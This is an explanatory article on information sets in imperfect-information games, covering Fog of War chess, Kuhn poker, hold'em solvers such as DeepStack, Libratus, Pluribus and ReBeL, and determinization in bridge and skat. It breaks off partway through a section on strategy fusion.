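# Information sets in imperfect-information games: how they grow and shrink during play, and what that means for search

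## What an information set is and what makes it grow or shrink

In game theory, an information set is the collection of situations that a player cannot tell apart, given everything that player has observed so far. For a poker player who sees nothing of the opponent's hand, the set has one entry for each hand the opponent might hold. The size of the set matters to people who write game-playing programs because it is small in some games and enormous in others, and it changes during play. In Fog of War chess, a variant of chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a player's set in this variant can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves.

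Swings like this matter because programs choose moves by search. A chess or Go program looks ahead through the possible continuations of the current position and picks the move that leads to the best results, regardless of how the game reached that position. In Fog of War chess, a program usually has to search from a set of candidate positions, and a method that gets through 300 candidates in the time available may be hopeless with 3 million. *On the complexity of Dark Chinese Chess* (2021) treats the average size of the set as a measure of a game's difficulty. It puts the set at the start of Dark Chinese Chess, a form of Chinese chess with hidden information, at roughly 10^17 members, so many that traditional search can hardly begin. Average size is a rough measure, though, because it doesn't show how much the set grows and shrinks during play, how likely each member is, or what the players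 know about each other's knowledge.

### Game trees, histories and positions

The formal model goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper "Extensive Games and the Problem of Information" gave it the form that game theorists still use, a tree. The game starts at the root. Each branch is a player's move or a chance event, such as the deal of a card, and each path ends at a leaf with a payoff for each player. A *history* is the full sequence of moves and chance events from the root to some point in the tree. A *position* describes only where the pieces or cards are now and anything else needed to continue play, such as whether a chess player may still castle. Many histories can end in the same position. For example, a chess player can bring out the king's knight and then the queen's knight, or the reverse, and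 reach the same position.

During play, each player receives *observations*, such as seeing a card or some squares. Two histories belong to the same information set for a player if that player has made the same moves and received the same observations, in the same order, in both. The members of the set are therefore histories. Programmers often keep a list of positions instead, which is shorter but leaves out how each position was reached.

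Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, explains the definition with Kuhn poker, a toy game played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts in a dollar and gets one card, so there are six possible deals. Player 1 then checks or bets another dollar, and the players go on to fold, call or show their cards. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so the information set has two members. It has two members at every decision in the game, because the betting is public and rules out neither card. Different rules about who sees what would change the sizes of the sets without changing the moves or the payoffs. If the dealer showed player 1 both cards, each of player 1's sets would have a single member. If player 2 had to play without looking at either card, each of player 2's sets would contain all six deals.

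A game has *perfect information* if every information set has exactly one member, as in ordinary chess and Go. In other games, an information set can grow or shrink throughout the game, as Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens (2018) note in *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess*.

Another standard assumption is *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget their own moves or anything they have observed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition does not include it; Battigalli and Bonanno, who work with the 1944 class of games, add it as a separate condition. Farina warns that solving a game can become intractable without it. A computer with enough memory can easily meet this condition. Under perfect recall, once an observation has ruled out a history, that history and everything that could have followed from it stay ruled out, although a position can drop out of the list and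 come back a move later.

### The two steps of the update

Suppose a program keeps a complete list of its information set. When the opponent makes a move that the program cannot see, the set grows because the program replaces each member with all its possible successors, one for every move the opponent could have made from there. The set shrinks when the program then deletes every member that conflicts with what it now observes. The program's own moves add no members, since it knows which move it chose and each member has just one successor, but what it observes after moving may let it delete many.

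As a rule of thumb:

new size = old size × hidden choices × fraction surviving the observation, less duplicates

"Hidden choices" here means the average number of moves the opponent might have made out of the player's sight. Duplicates arise only when the list holds positions, because two different positions can then lead to the same next position.

Suppose an information set has 300 members, the opponent has about ten hidden choices per move, and the player observes nothing useful. If there are no duplicates, the set grows about tenfold with each move and reaches about 3 million members after four. If the player then makes an observation that is consistent with only 1 member in 10,000, the set shrinks back to about 300. This doesn't require luck, because an observation with 10,000 possible outcomes, each consistent with an equal share of the members, leaves 1 in 10,000 whatever the outcome.

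The rule also shows in which games the information set's size will fluctuate. If every action after the deal is public, the growth factor is one, so the set can only shrink or stay the same size. If pieces move unseen, the factor may well be ten or more. At a factor of ten, the set stays the same size only if observations eliminate an average of nine in ten members each turn.

All this assumes that the list fits in memory. When it does not, even sampling one member means constructing it from the record of observations, which can be hard. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) proves this with an artificial game. Player 1 secretly sets a number of switches to true or false. On every later turn the players see a randomly chosen clue, a statement about three of the switches that is correct for the secret setting, such as "this one is true,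 or that one is false, or that one is true". To name even one setting that fits all the clues, player 2 has to solve a satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no efficient general method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the worst case, and in poker a program can simply list all the possible hands.

### A worked example: one unseen king

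A king stands alone on a chessboard, on d4. An observer knows this, then looks away while the king makes three moves. After one move, the king may be on any of the 8 squares around d4. After two, it may be on any square in the block from b2 to f6, including d4, and after three, on any square in the block from a1 to g7.

| Unseen moves | Possible squares | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
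| 2 | 25 | 64 |
| 3 | 49 | 512 |

The number of histories grows eightfold with each move, because the king cannot reach the edge of the board before its third move and so always has eight moves available. The number of squares grows much more slowly because different routes can lead to the same square. On the third move, the 25 squares have 200 successors, of which 151 are duplicates.

The observer now gets one look at the nine squares from c3 to e5. If the king is there, 1 possible square remains, and if it is not, the look rules out 9 squares and leaves 40. The gain from an empty look fades quickly. After one more unseen move, the king could be on any of 63 squares, which is every square on the board except d4. The eight squares around d4 are possible again because the king could have stepped back in from outside the block.

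Suppose instead that the look reveals the king on d4. The position is now certain, but 24 histories still lead to it, one for each three-move round trip. With no other pieces on the board, the differences between these histories don't matter. They would matter if the king's owner could glimpse something from each square along the way, because the owner might then know different things after different trips, and a list of positions doesn't record what the owner knows. Markowitz and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of measuring an information set. One counts only the possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, while the other counts the same arrangement more than once if the opponent's knowledge could differ. They point out that the two counts agree in Texas hold'em, since the players know which cards are public and which are private. In games where a player can learn something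 in secret, the counts can differ greatly.

Many programs merge histories anyway to save memory. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, call two histories *transpositions* if their futures are identical, with the same legal moves, observations and payoffs. Ignoring the draw rules, two chess histories qualify when the pieces stand on the same squares with the same rights to castle and to capture *en passant*. Merging such histories can still introduce errors, because the opponent may have had different reasons to play into each of them. Zhang and Sandholm expect this to make a program over-optimistic in games such as poker. In Fog of War chess they think the effect is minor, because information does not last long and the value of a position depends mostly on where the pieces are.

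### Beliefs and effective size

So far every member of the set has counted equally. If the king chose its moves at random, all 512 histories are equally likely, but the squares are not. The king is on d4 with probability 24/512, nearly 5%, and on a1 with probability 1/512, since it can only get there by three diagonal steps. Each of the eight squares around d4 has probability 27/512. The block from c3 to e5 therefore has 18% of the possible squares but 47% of the probability, so it is a much better place to look than its area suggests.

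A *belief* is a probability for each member of the information set. If the king had been heading for a particular corner, the belief would be quite different although the set was the same, so a belief depends on the opponent's strategy as well as on the rules. Solinas and colleagues give the general formula. The probability of reaching a history is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and all the players' moves along it, and the belief in that history is its share of the total for the whole set. The player's own moves cancel out, because the player made the same moves with the same information along every member. What remains is

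belief in h = C(h) × O(h) ÷ the sum of C × O over all members

where C(h) is the probability of the chance events in history h and O(h) is the probability that the opponent, following their strategy, makes the moves in h.

Kuhn poker illustrates the formula. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. Player 1 is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king, and player 1's strategy is to bet with every king and one jack in three. The king and the jack then have weights 1 and 1/3, so player 2 should believe player 1 has the king with probability 3/4. The bet has raised this probability from 1/2 without removing either member from the information set. Calling loses two dollars three times in four and wins two dollars otherwise, for an average loss of one dollar, the same as folding. Player 2 should always call if player 1 bluffs with more than a third of jacks, and always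 fold if player 1 bluffs with fewer.

A strategy like player 1's, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities, is a *mixed strategy*. A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In every equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 opens the betting with a jack a third as often as with a king. In real play, only the opponent knows O(h). Programs that aim at equilibrium avoid this problem by computing both players' strategies together, and the same calculation produces the beliefs.

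The number of members in an information set may overstate how uncertain a player is, because a few members can hold most of the probability. Entropy, measured in bits, accounts for this. It is the sum of −p × log2(p) over the members, where p is the probability of each. Two to the power of the entropy gives an effective size, the number of equally likely members that would leave the player just as uncertain. The randomly moving king has 49 possible squares, an entropy of 5.18 bits and an effective size of about 36. If one position in a set of a million has a probability of 99% and the others are equally likely, the effective size is only about 1.2. A program that sampled from that set by probability would draw the same position nearly every time, while one that sampled uniformly would almost never draw it.

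When the members are equally likely, using entropy also means that the rule of thumb involves adding rather than multiplying. If the set grows tenfold with each move, its entropy rises by about 3.3 bits per move, or about 13.3 bits over four moves. The observation that leaves 1 member in 10,000 lowers the entropy by the same amount.

### What the other player knows

The value of a move depends on what the opponent believes as well as on where the hidden cards or pieces are, because the opponent also has an information set and will act on it. Markowitz and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme assumptions that a chess player whose pieces are hidden could make. A player who assumes that the opponent sees everything will never try to sneak up on anyone, and one who assumes that the opponent sees nothing will take reckless risks. Both assumptions lead to bad moves, even if the player is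 right about where the opponent's pieces are. Determinization samples one full position and searches it as if nothing were hidden. It therefore makes the first assumption for both players, and bridge players have found cases where this fails.

In Kuhn poker, when player 1 holds the king, the profit from a bet depends on whether player 2 calls with the queen. That depends on how likely player 2 thinks a jack is, which depends on how often player 1 bets with jacks. Player 1 therefore cannot work out the best play with the king without also considering how to play a jack, despite knowing that the card is not a jack. In a game of perfect information, a program can safely ignore any situation it knows is not the real one.

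The histories a player has to take into account form the *common-knowledge set*, the smallest set such that all players know the true history is in it, all know that all know this, and so on without end. One can build it by starting with the player's own information set, adding every opponent information set that shares a history with it, then every information set of the player's that shares a history with the result, and repeating until nothing new is added. In Kuhn poker, this procedure reaches all six deals, although each player considers only two possible.

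The common-knowledge set can be larger than the information sets by any factor. Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 paper shows this with a game called N-matching pennies. Chance picks a whole number n from 1 to N. Player 1 learns n/2 rounded down, and player 2 learns (n+1)/2 rounded down. Then both choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 scores n if both choose heads, N − n if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. Suppose N is 10 and n is 4. Both players learn the number 2, which tells player 1 that n is 4 or 5 and player 2 that n is 3 or 4. But player 1 has to allow for a player 2 who has narrowed n to 3 or 4, or to 5 or 6. A player 2 who thinks n could be 3 has to allow for a player 1 who has narrowed it to 2 or 3. The chain continues in both directions until it includes every number from 1 to 10, so even though both players know that n is not 10, this is not common knowledge.

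Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, distinguish common knowledge from *public* information, which arrives in a way that makes it obviously common knowledge, such as a card laid face up on the table. In their example, a traveller would like a lift from the airport and a friend would be happy to give one. Each knows this about the other, but if they have never talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. Recognising public information takes hardly any of the reasoning about other people's reasoning that working out common knowledge can require. Public information is also often enough to divide a large game into parts that a program can treat almost separately.

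That division makes *subgame solving* possible, in which a program computes a better strategy during play for the part of the game that can still be reached. According to Zhang and Sandholm, every such method they knew of before 2021 began by listing the common-knowledge set or approximating it from samples. The work this takes depends little on how uncertain the player is. In N-matching pennies with N equal to one million, a player who has narrowed the number down to two candidates would still have to start from a list of a million.

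## Texas hold'em poker: about a thousand hidden hands, all of them solved at once

Information sets in Texas hold'em are small, and they stay nearly the same size from the first bet to the last. Each player gets two private cards. Three public cards are then dealt together (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and again after each of these deals. A player can fold and give up the pot, call to match the last bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and the best five-card hand made from a player's private cards and the public cards wins. Most research is on the two-player no-limit game, where a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

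### A set that hardly shrinks

A deck of 52 cards contains 1,326 two-card hands. After looking at their own cards, a player can rule out every hand that includes either of them, which leaves 1,225 for the opponent. The flop reduces this to 1,081, the turn to 1,035 and the river to 990. Markowitz and colleagues measure the uncertainty in the two-player game by averaging the four counts, which gives about 1,083 hands. As in Kuhn poker, bets don't change the count, because they are public and the rules allow any bet with any cards.

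Bets change the belief about which hand the opponent holds. Suppose all five public cards are out and the opponent's 990 possible hands, all equally likely, consist of 90 strong hands, 300 middling ones and 600 weak ones. The opponent then bets, following a strategy of betting with every strong hand, no middling hand and one weak hand in ten. The three groups now have weights of 90, 0 and 60, so the probability of a strong hand rises from 9% to 90/150, or 60%. The 300 middling hands have a probability of zero but stay in the information set, because the opponent may be following some other strategy. If the opponent bluffed with one weak hand in five instead, the probability of a strong hand would be only 43%.

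This one bet reduces the effective size of the set, as defined by its entropy, from 990 hands to about 377. It removes 1.4 bits, whereas all five public cards together removed only 0.3.

*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how the six-player program Pluribus tracks the probability that each player holds each possible hand. Every hand starts at 1/1,326, and at the end of each betting round Pluribus updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above. It does this for all players, including itself, from the viewpoint of an outsider who sees none of the private cards.

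### A common-knowledge set that fits in memory

The outsider's view matters because each player has to consider what the opponent thinks is possible. A player with two aces faces 1,225 possible hands. An opponent with any one of those hands has to consider 1,225 hands for the player, most of them without an ace. Two rounds of this reasoning reach every possible pair of hands, and further rounds add none because both players see the same betting and public cards. The common-knowledge set before the flop therefore has 1,326 × 1,225 members, or about 1.6 million. A computer can easily hold that many in memory, as Zhang and Sandholm point out, but the common-knowledge set in Fog of War chess is far too large to list.

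A program can summarise the set in a *public belief state*, which consists of the public record and, for each player, a probability for every hand that player might hold. Two-player hold'em requires 2 × 1,326 = 2,652 probabilities. To get the probability of each pair of hands, the program multiplies the two players' probabilities for those hands, leaves out pairs that share a card and rescales the rest.

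*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary card game to explain why this summary is so useful. Each of two players gets one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards, which takes 156 probabilities. The referee then picks a move using the probabilities for the player's actual card, and everyone updates the probabilities of both cards by Bayes' rule. The two versions are strategically identical if the players in the original already know each other's strategies, but the second has no private information. Its positions are public belief states. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each public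 belief state has a definite value, as a chess position does.

A single pair of hands has no value of its own, because the value of a bet with two aces depends on which other hands the player would bet with. In a real match, a program can only estimate the opponent's half of the public belief state.

### Counterfactual regret minimization, step by step

Programs compute the strategies themselves with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which plays a game against itself over and over:

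1. At every information set, give all moves equal probability.
2. Work out the average payoff of each move if both players otherwise follow their current strategies, and the average payoff of the current mixture of moves.
3. Subtract the mixture's payoff from each move's payoff and add the difference to a running total for that move, its *regret*.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to the regrets, counting negative ones as zero. If no regret is positive, make all moves equally likely again.
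5. Return to step 2. At the end, output the average of all the strategies.

"Counterfactual" means that step 2 weights payoffs by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that information set if the player were trying to reach it. The weight excludes the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions, so the algorithm keeps improving decisions that the current strategy avoids.

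Two iterations of Kuhn poker show how the method works. Suppose player 1 has the jack and both players start by choosing at random. A bet wins $1 if player 2 folds and loses $2 if player 2 calls, for an average of −$0.50. Checking averages −$1.25, because the jack loses every showdown and player 1, still choosing at random, calls half of the bets that follow. The mixture averages −$0.875, so betting has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375, and in the second iteration player 1 bets with every jack. But player 2 has also updated its regrets and now calls every bet with a queen or a king. Betting therefore loses $2, while checking and then folding loses $1. The regret for betting stays at 0.375, and the regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.625. After these two updates, player 1 bets with 37.5% of jacks in the third iteration, which is already close to the equilibrium maximum of one third.

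The strategies keep swinging back and forth, but their average approaches an equilibrium. This is guaranteed for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The bound on the remaining error falls with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. To save time, many programs use Monte Carlo CFR, which explores all of one player's moves but only a random sample of the opponent's moves and the cards.

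In 2015, a version of CFR essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^13 decision points. The no-limit game has about 10^161, too many to visit even once. Programmers therefore solved a simplified game that treated similar bets and similar hands as the same, and used the result as a blueprint for the real one. But *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four programs of this kind could each lose more than three big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) to an opponent who knew their strategies. Folding every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

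### Why the current hand is not enough

Subgame solving can improve a blueprint during play by modelling the rest of the game in finer detail. As with the king in Kuhn poker, a program can't do this by considering only the cards it holds. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus first calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold, balancing those choices against each other, and then looks up the move for its real hand.

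Even a plan for every hand can go wrong if it ignores the rest of the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a game called Coin Toss. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it is heads and costs 50 cents if it is tails. Otherwise player 1 plays, and player 2 must guess how it landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The choice to play resembles a bet in poker because player 2 sees the choice but doesn't know how the coin landed.

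Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75% of the time. Player 1 then averages the same by playing as by selling, whichever side came up, and breaks even overall. If the two sale values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time instead. The swap changes nothing that happens after player 1 chooses to play, so player 2 cannot find the best strategy by studying only that part of the game.

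Suppose that a blueprint has player 1 play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. It has player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeit, which costs a dollar. When player 1 plays, the blueprint implies a 60% chance of heads. A program that solves the subgame using this probability will always guess heads. Player 1 can then average 75 cents by selling every heads and playing every tails, compared with at most 50 cents against the blueprint. Subgame solving that takes the blueprint's beliefs as given is called *unsafe* because the new strategy can be worse than the one it replaces.

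### Offering the opponent what they already had

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) introduced a method called Resolve that avoids this. The program adds an imaginary choice for the opponent just before the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent may either enter the subgame or take a payment equal to the most that hand could have earned there against the old strategy. The program deals these imaginary hands without assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint to get there. It then solves the enlarged subgame with CFR and uses its own side of the solution.

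The opponent does no worse with any hand than before, because they can always take the payment, and no better, because the program could fall back on its old strategy, which holds every hand to its old value. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, the solution therefore cannot give them a reason to steer towards the subgame with different hands than before.

In Coin Toss, the payments are zero for heads and 50 cents for tails, the most that player 1 could average by playing each side against the blueprint. To hold player 1 to these amounts, player 2 must guess heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time, so it cannot always guess heads. The blueprint already meets both conditions even though it sometimes forfeits pointlessly, so Resolve may not improve on it. Burch and colleagues designed Resolve mainly to save memory. A program can discard a subgame strategy, keep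 only the payments, and rebuild an equally safe strategy when it needs one.

A later method, Maxmargin, aims for actual improvement. It calculates how far the new strategy lowers the value of each opposing hand below its payment, and makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible. In Coin Toss, this means player 2 guesses heads 62.5% of the time, which leaves player 1 a quarter of a dollar worse off whether the coin lands heads or tails.

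| Player 2's strategy | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Most player 1 can average over the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 50 cents |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0% | 75 cents |
| Resolve | at least 50% | at least 25% | 25 to 50 cents |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5 cents |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 75% | 0 |

Neither safe method reaches the equilibrium, because both prevent player 1 from gaining anything by playing heads. That is too cautious, since player 1 must give up a 50-cent sale to play it. Brown and Sandholm's *reach* subgame solving raises the payment for each hand by what the opponent gives up to get there. With the payment for heads raised to 50 cents, Maxmargin guesses evenly and player 1's best average falls to 25 cents. If the opponent's mistake could have led to several subgames, the program has to divide the increase among them so that the opponent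 can't collect it more than once.

### From DeepStack to ReBeL

Four programs used these ideas to play against professionals. Their results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

DeepStack solves a new subgame every time it acts, a method that Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving. Between decisions it stores only the probabilities of its own possible hands and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. After its own move it updates both, and after a new public card it removes its own impossible hands and looks up the values for that card. After the opponent's move it changes nothing, because the stored values are still safe limits whatever the opponent did. It therefore never needs to guess the opponent's strategy or round an unusual bet to a familiar one.

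Solving to the end of the game would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few moves ahead. At that depth, a neural network takes the public cards, the size of the pot and the probabilities of each player's possible hands, and estimates what each hand is worth. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, so each search covers about 10 million decision points and takes less than five seconds on one graphics card. Limiting the bet sizes removes the formal guarantee that DeepStack's play comes close to equilibrium.

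In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game, and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Only 11 of them finished the agreed 3,000 hands. Against those 11, DeepStack's estimated margin was 394, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) later found in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* that their own reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, a strong program that relies on a blueprint. A version with improved networks and CFR beat Slumbot by a very large margin.

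Libratus faced stronger opponents. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. It beat each of them and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall. It mostly follows a detailed blueprint for the first two betting rounds, then solves subgames to the end of the hand (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). If an opponent bets an amount missing from the blueprint, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes the bet. Each night it extended the blueprint to cover bet sizes its opponents had favoured that day. Its version of Maxmargin uses estimated payoffs instead of strict upper limits, which makes it less cautious but adds a small, bounded risk.

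Brown and Sandholm also compared safe and unsafe solving in smaller poker games, where they could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. Safe solving cut this amount to less than a quarter in every game. Unsafe solving cut it even further in one game but raised it nearly tenfold in another. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, when play first reached the third betting round, because that method needs less preparation and often works well.

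Pluribus (2019) played six-player hold'em, where even CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it used unsafe solving throughout. This was about four times faster because the program could skip hands that a player would already have folded. To limit the risk, Pluribus restarted each search from the beginning of the current betting round and allowed for opponents having changed strategy since then. Where the search stopped, each player could continue with the blueprint or with a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 with a standard error of 15. Both results are narrowly significant on the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm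 used.

In 2020, ReBeL learned the values of public belief states through self-play, so it trained on situations that arise in real games. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on random beliefs instead, it learned nothing useful. ReBeL also replaced the imaginary payments with a simpler safeguard. It picks one CFR iteration at random and takes its beliefs from that iteration's strategies. The opponent cannot know which iteration was picked, and ReBeL's play, averaged over all possible picks, is an approximate equilibrium. In 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, one of the four specialists who had played Libratus, ReBeL won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 with a standard deviation of 78, so the uncertainty is too large to show that ReBeL is stronger.

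Continual re-solving has since spread beyond poker. *Student of Games* (2021) presents it as the counterpart of ordinary game search and uses it in a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information.

### A thousand hands instead of a million pairs

A subgame in two-player hold'em contains over a million pairs of hands, and CFR may have to go through it hundreds of times in a few seconds. Each player's choices depend only on the public record and that player's own hand, so a program can carry one list of about a thousand probabilities for each player through the tree instead of listing the pairs.

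Pairs of hands matter again at a showdown, where the program has to compare them. On the river, each player has 1,081 possible hands to an observer who sees only the board, and comparing each of them with 990 opposing hands would take about 1.07 million comparisons. The program can avoid this by sorting the hands by strength and going through them once from weakest to strongest, adding up the opponent's probabilities. When it reaches a hand, the running total is the probability that the opponent has a weaker one, except that it wrongly includes hands that share a card with the player's own. To correct this, the program also keeps a separate total for each of the 52 cards and subtracts the totals for the player's two cards.

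Zhang and Sandholm credit optimizations of this kind to a 2011 paper by Johanson and colleagues. With these optimizations, the computation needed for subgame solving in poker depends on the size of the information set rather than the common-knowledge set. This matters even more with extra players. Six players can receive their private cards in about 1.5 × 10^18 ways, and Zhang and Sandholm conclude that Pluribus would not have been feasible without the optimizations.

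### How the cost grows

Even with the shortcut, the program must compute a plan for every hand that either player might hold. Omaha, a form of poker in which each player gets four private cards, has 270,725 possible hands, about 200 times as many as hold'em. The number of pairs of hands rises from 1.6 million to about 53 billion. The program can still list every hand, but each step of CFR has to update a much longer list.

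Programs that stop their search early face another difficulty, because their networks must estimate values for any combination of beliefs. The input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of private situations the players could be in. DeepStack sorted its hands into 1,000 groups to keep the input manageable. Training also takes more computation with a larger set of hands, because beliefs can vary more and the network needs examples of many of them. Solinas and colleagues observe that most earlier work avoided the difficulty by choosing games in which a program can write out the whole public belief state.

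Hold'em stays manageable because the number of private situations never grows after the deal. If players could secretly swap a card on each turn, the program would have to plan for every sequence of swaps, and the number of sequences would multiply with every turn. Brown and colleagues expect ReBeL to be intractable for a similar reason in reconnaissance blind chess, where players gather information in private and have very little common knowledge.

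## Bridge and other trick-taking games: sets that shrink with every card

In a trick-taking game, players move by playing their hidden cards, so the information sets shrink with every card played, whereas in hold'em no bet rules out a hand. Most of the research on trick-taking games concerns contract bridge. Four players form two partnerships and get 13 cards each. In an auction, the two sides bid for the right to name the trump suit, and the winners commit to taking a certain number of the 13 tricks. One of the winners, the declarer, plays both of the partnership's hands. The other, the dummy, lays their cards face up after a defender leads the first card. Each player contributes one card to a trick and has to follow the suit led if possible. The highest card of that suit wins, unless someone who has run out of the suit plays a trump.

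### Counting the unseen cards

The declarer sees 26 cards and the two defenders hold the other 26, 13 each. Choosing one defender's hand fixes the other's, so the number of possible splits is the number of ways to choose 13 cards from 26:

C(26, 13) = 26! ÷ (13! × 13!) = 10,400,600

The opening lead shows one of the leader's cards. By the time the declarer first has to choose a card, 25 are unseen and the number has halved to C(25, 12) = 5,200,300. From then on it falls with every trick, as long as both defenders keep following suit:

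| Tricks played | Unseen cards | Calculation | Possible splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | C(26, 13) | 10,400,600 |
| 1 | 24 | C(24, 12) | 2,704,156 |
| 5 | 16 | C(16, 8) | 12,870 |
| 8 | 10 | C(10, 5) | 252 |
| 12 | 2 | C(2, 1) | 2 |

Each of these tricks removes about three quarters of the members. The set shrinks much more when a defender fails to follow suit. Suppose the defenders hold five cards in the suit led to the first trick, and one of them plays a different suit. The other defender must have started with all five and still has four. This leaves 20 unseen cards to place, 8 with the defender who followed suit and 12 with the one who did not. There are C(20, 8) = 125,970 ways to do that, about 21 times fewer than if both had followed.

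The set never grows again, because every play is public. Each split of the unseen cards corresponds to exactly one history, so a list of the splits contains no duplicates. Like the betting in poker, the auction changes how likely the declarer thinks each split is, but not how many splits are possible.

The difficulty lies in what the players know about each other, since a few million deals would fit in a computer's memory. To an outsider who sees only the dummy, each of the other three players could hold any of C(39, 13) hands, about 8.1 billion, compared with 1,326 in hold'em. The common-knowledge set has about 8.4 × 10^16 members, so a program cannot use CFR to plan for every hand as it does in poker.

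Skat, the German national card game, has smaller information sets than bridge. Three players get 10 cards each from a deck of 32, and the other two cards lie face down. A player who has seen only their own hand faces C(22, 10) × C(12, 10) = 42,678,636 possible arrangements of the rest. For a declarer who picks up the two spare cards, the number falls to C(20, 10) = 184,756. Even so, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) conclude in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* that solving even a single deal of skat is infeasible.

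### Sampling deals and turning the cards face up

Bridge and skat programs therefore mostly use determinization, which also goes by the name of perfect-information Monte Carlo. David Levy proposed it for bridge in 1989, and Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB put it into practice in 1998. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, describes three steps:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, in ways that fit the bidding and the play so far.
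2. For each of these deals and each card the program could play, work out the result if everyone could see all the cards and played perfectly from then on.
3. Add up the results for each card over all the deals, and play the card with the highest total.

GIB usually samples 50 deals. This can be enough because the error of an average depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the set. If a line of play works in half the deals in the set, its success rate in a sample of 50 will be within about 7 percentage points of the true rate two-thirds of the time, whether the set has a thousand members or ten million. However, the sample can miss a rare layout altogether, and the program may then fail to take a precaution that had no downside.

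The second step needs a fast solver. GIB solves a full deal with the cards face up in about a second on 1990s hardware, and it saves time by storing results for whole groups of positions. If the analysis proves that only the ace, king and queen of spades can affect the result, GIB stores a single answer for all positions that differ only in the lower spades.

GIB also gives the deals different weights. If a defender with the king would usually have played it on an earlier trick, and this defender did not, then deals that place the king in this defender's hand count for less.

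In 1994, the world champion Bob Hamman said that bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless". Ginsberg tested GIB on 180 problems from a commercial teaching program. It solved 100 of them, while Bridge Baron, an established rival, solved fewer than a fifth. GIB also entered a 12-problem contest at the 1998 world championships in Lille. *Last chance* (Robson, 1998) reports that the problems had taken their Swiss composer years to devise. Against 34 of the world's best card players, GIB led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. All the other competitive bridge programs soon switched to similar methods.

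Kermit, the first skat program to play at expert level, also uses determinization. Edelkamp (2025), in *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games*, still describes determinization as a state-of-the-art method and considers it undecided whether people or computers are better at bridge and skat, especially at bidding. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), newly discovered algorithms played against WBridge5, a bridge program that uses determinization.

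### Strategy fusion

In 1998, Ian Frank and David Basin showed that determinization makes two kinds of mistake, no matter how many deals it samples. The first is *strategy fusion*. In Ginsberg's example, a declarer can make the contract in several ways, depending on which defender has the queen of spades, and both defenders are equally likely to have it.

| Line of play | West has the queen | East has the queen | Success rate with the cards face up | Real success rate |
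|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | Wins | Loses | 50% | 50% |
| B: play East for the queen | Loses | Wins | 50% | 50% |
| C: put off the guess | Wins | Wins | 100% | 50% |
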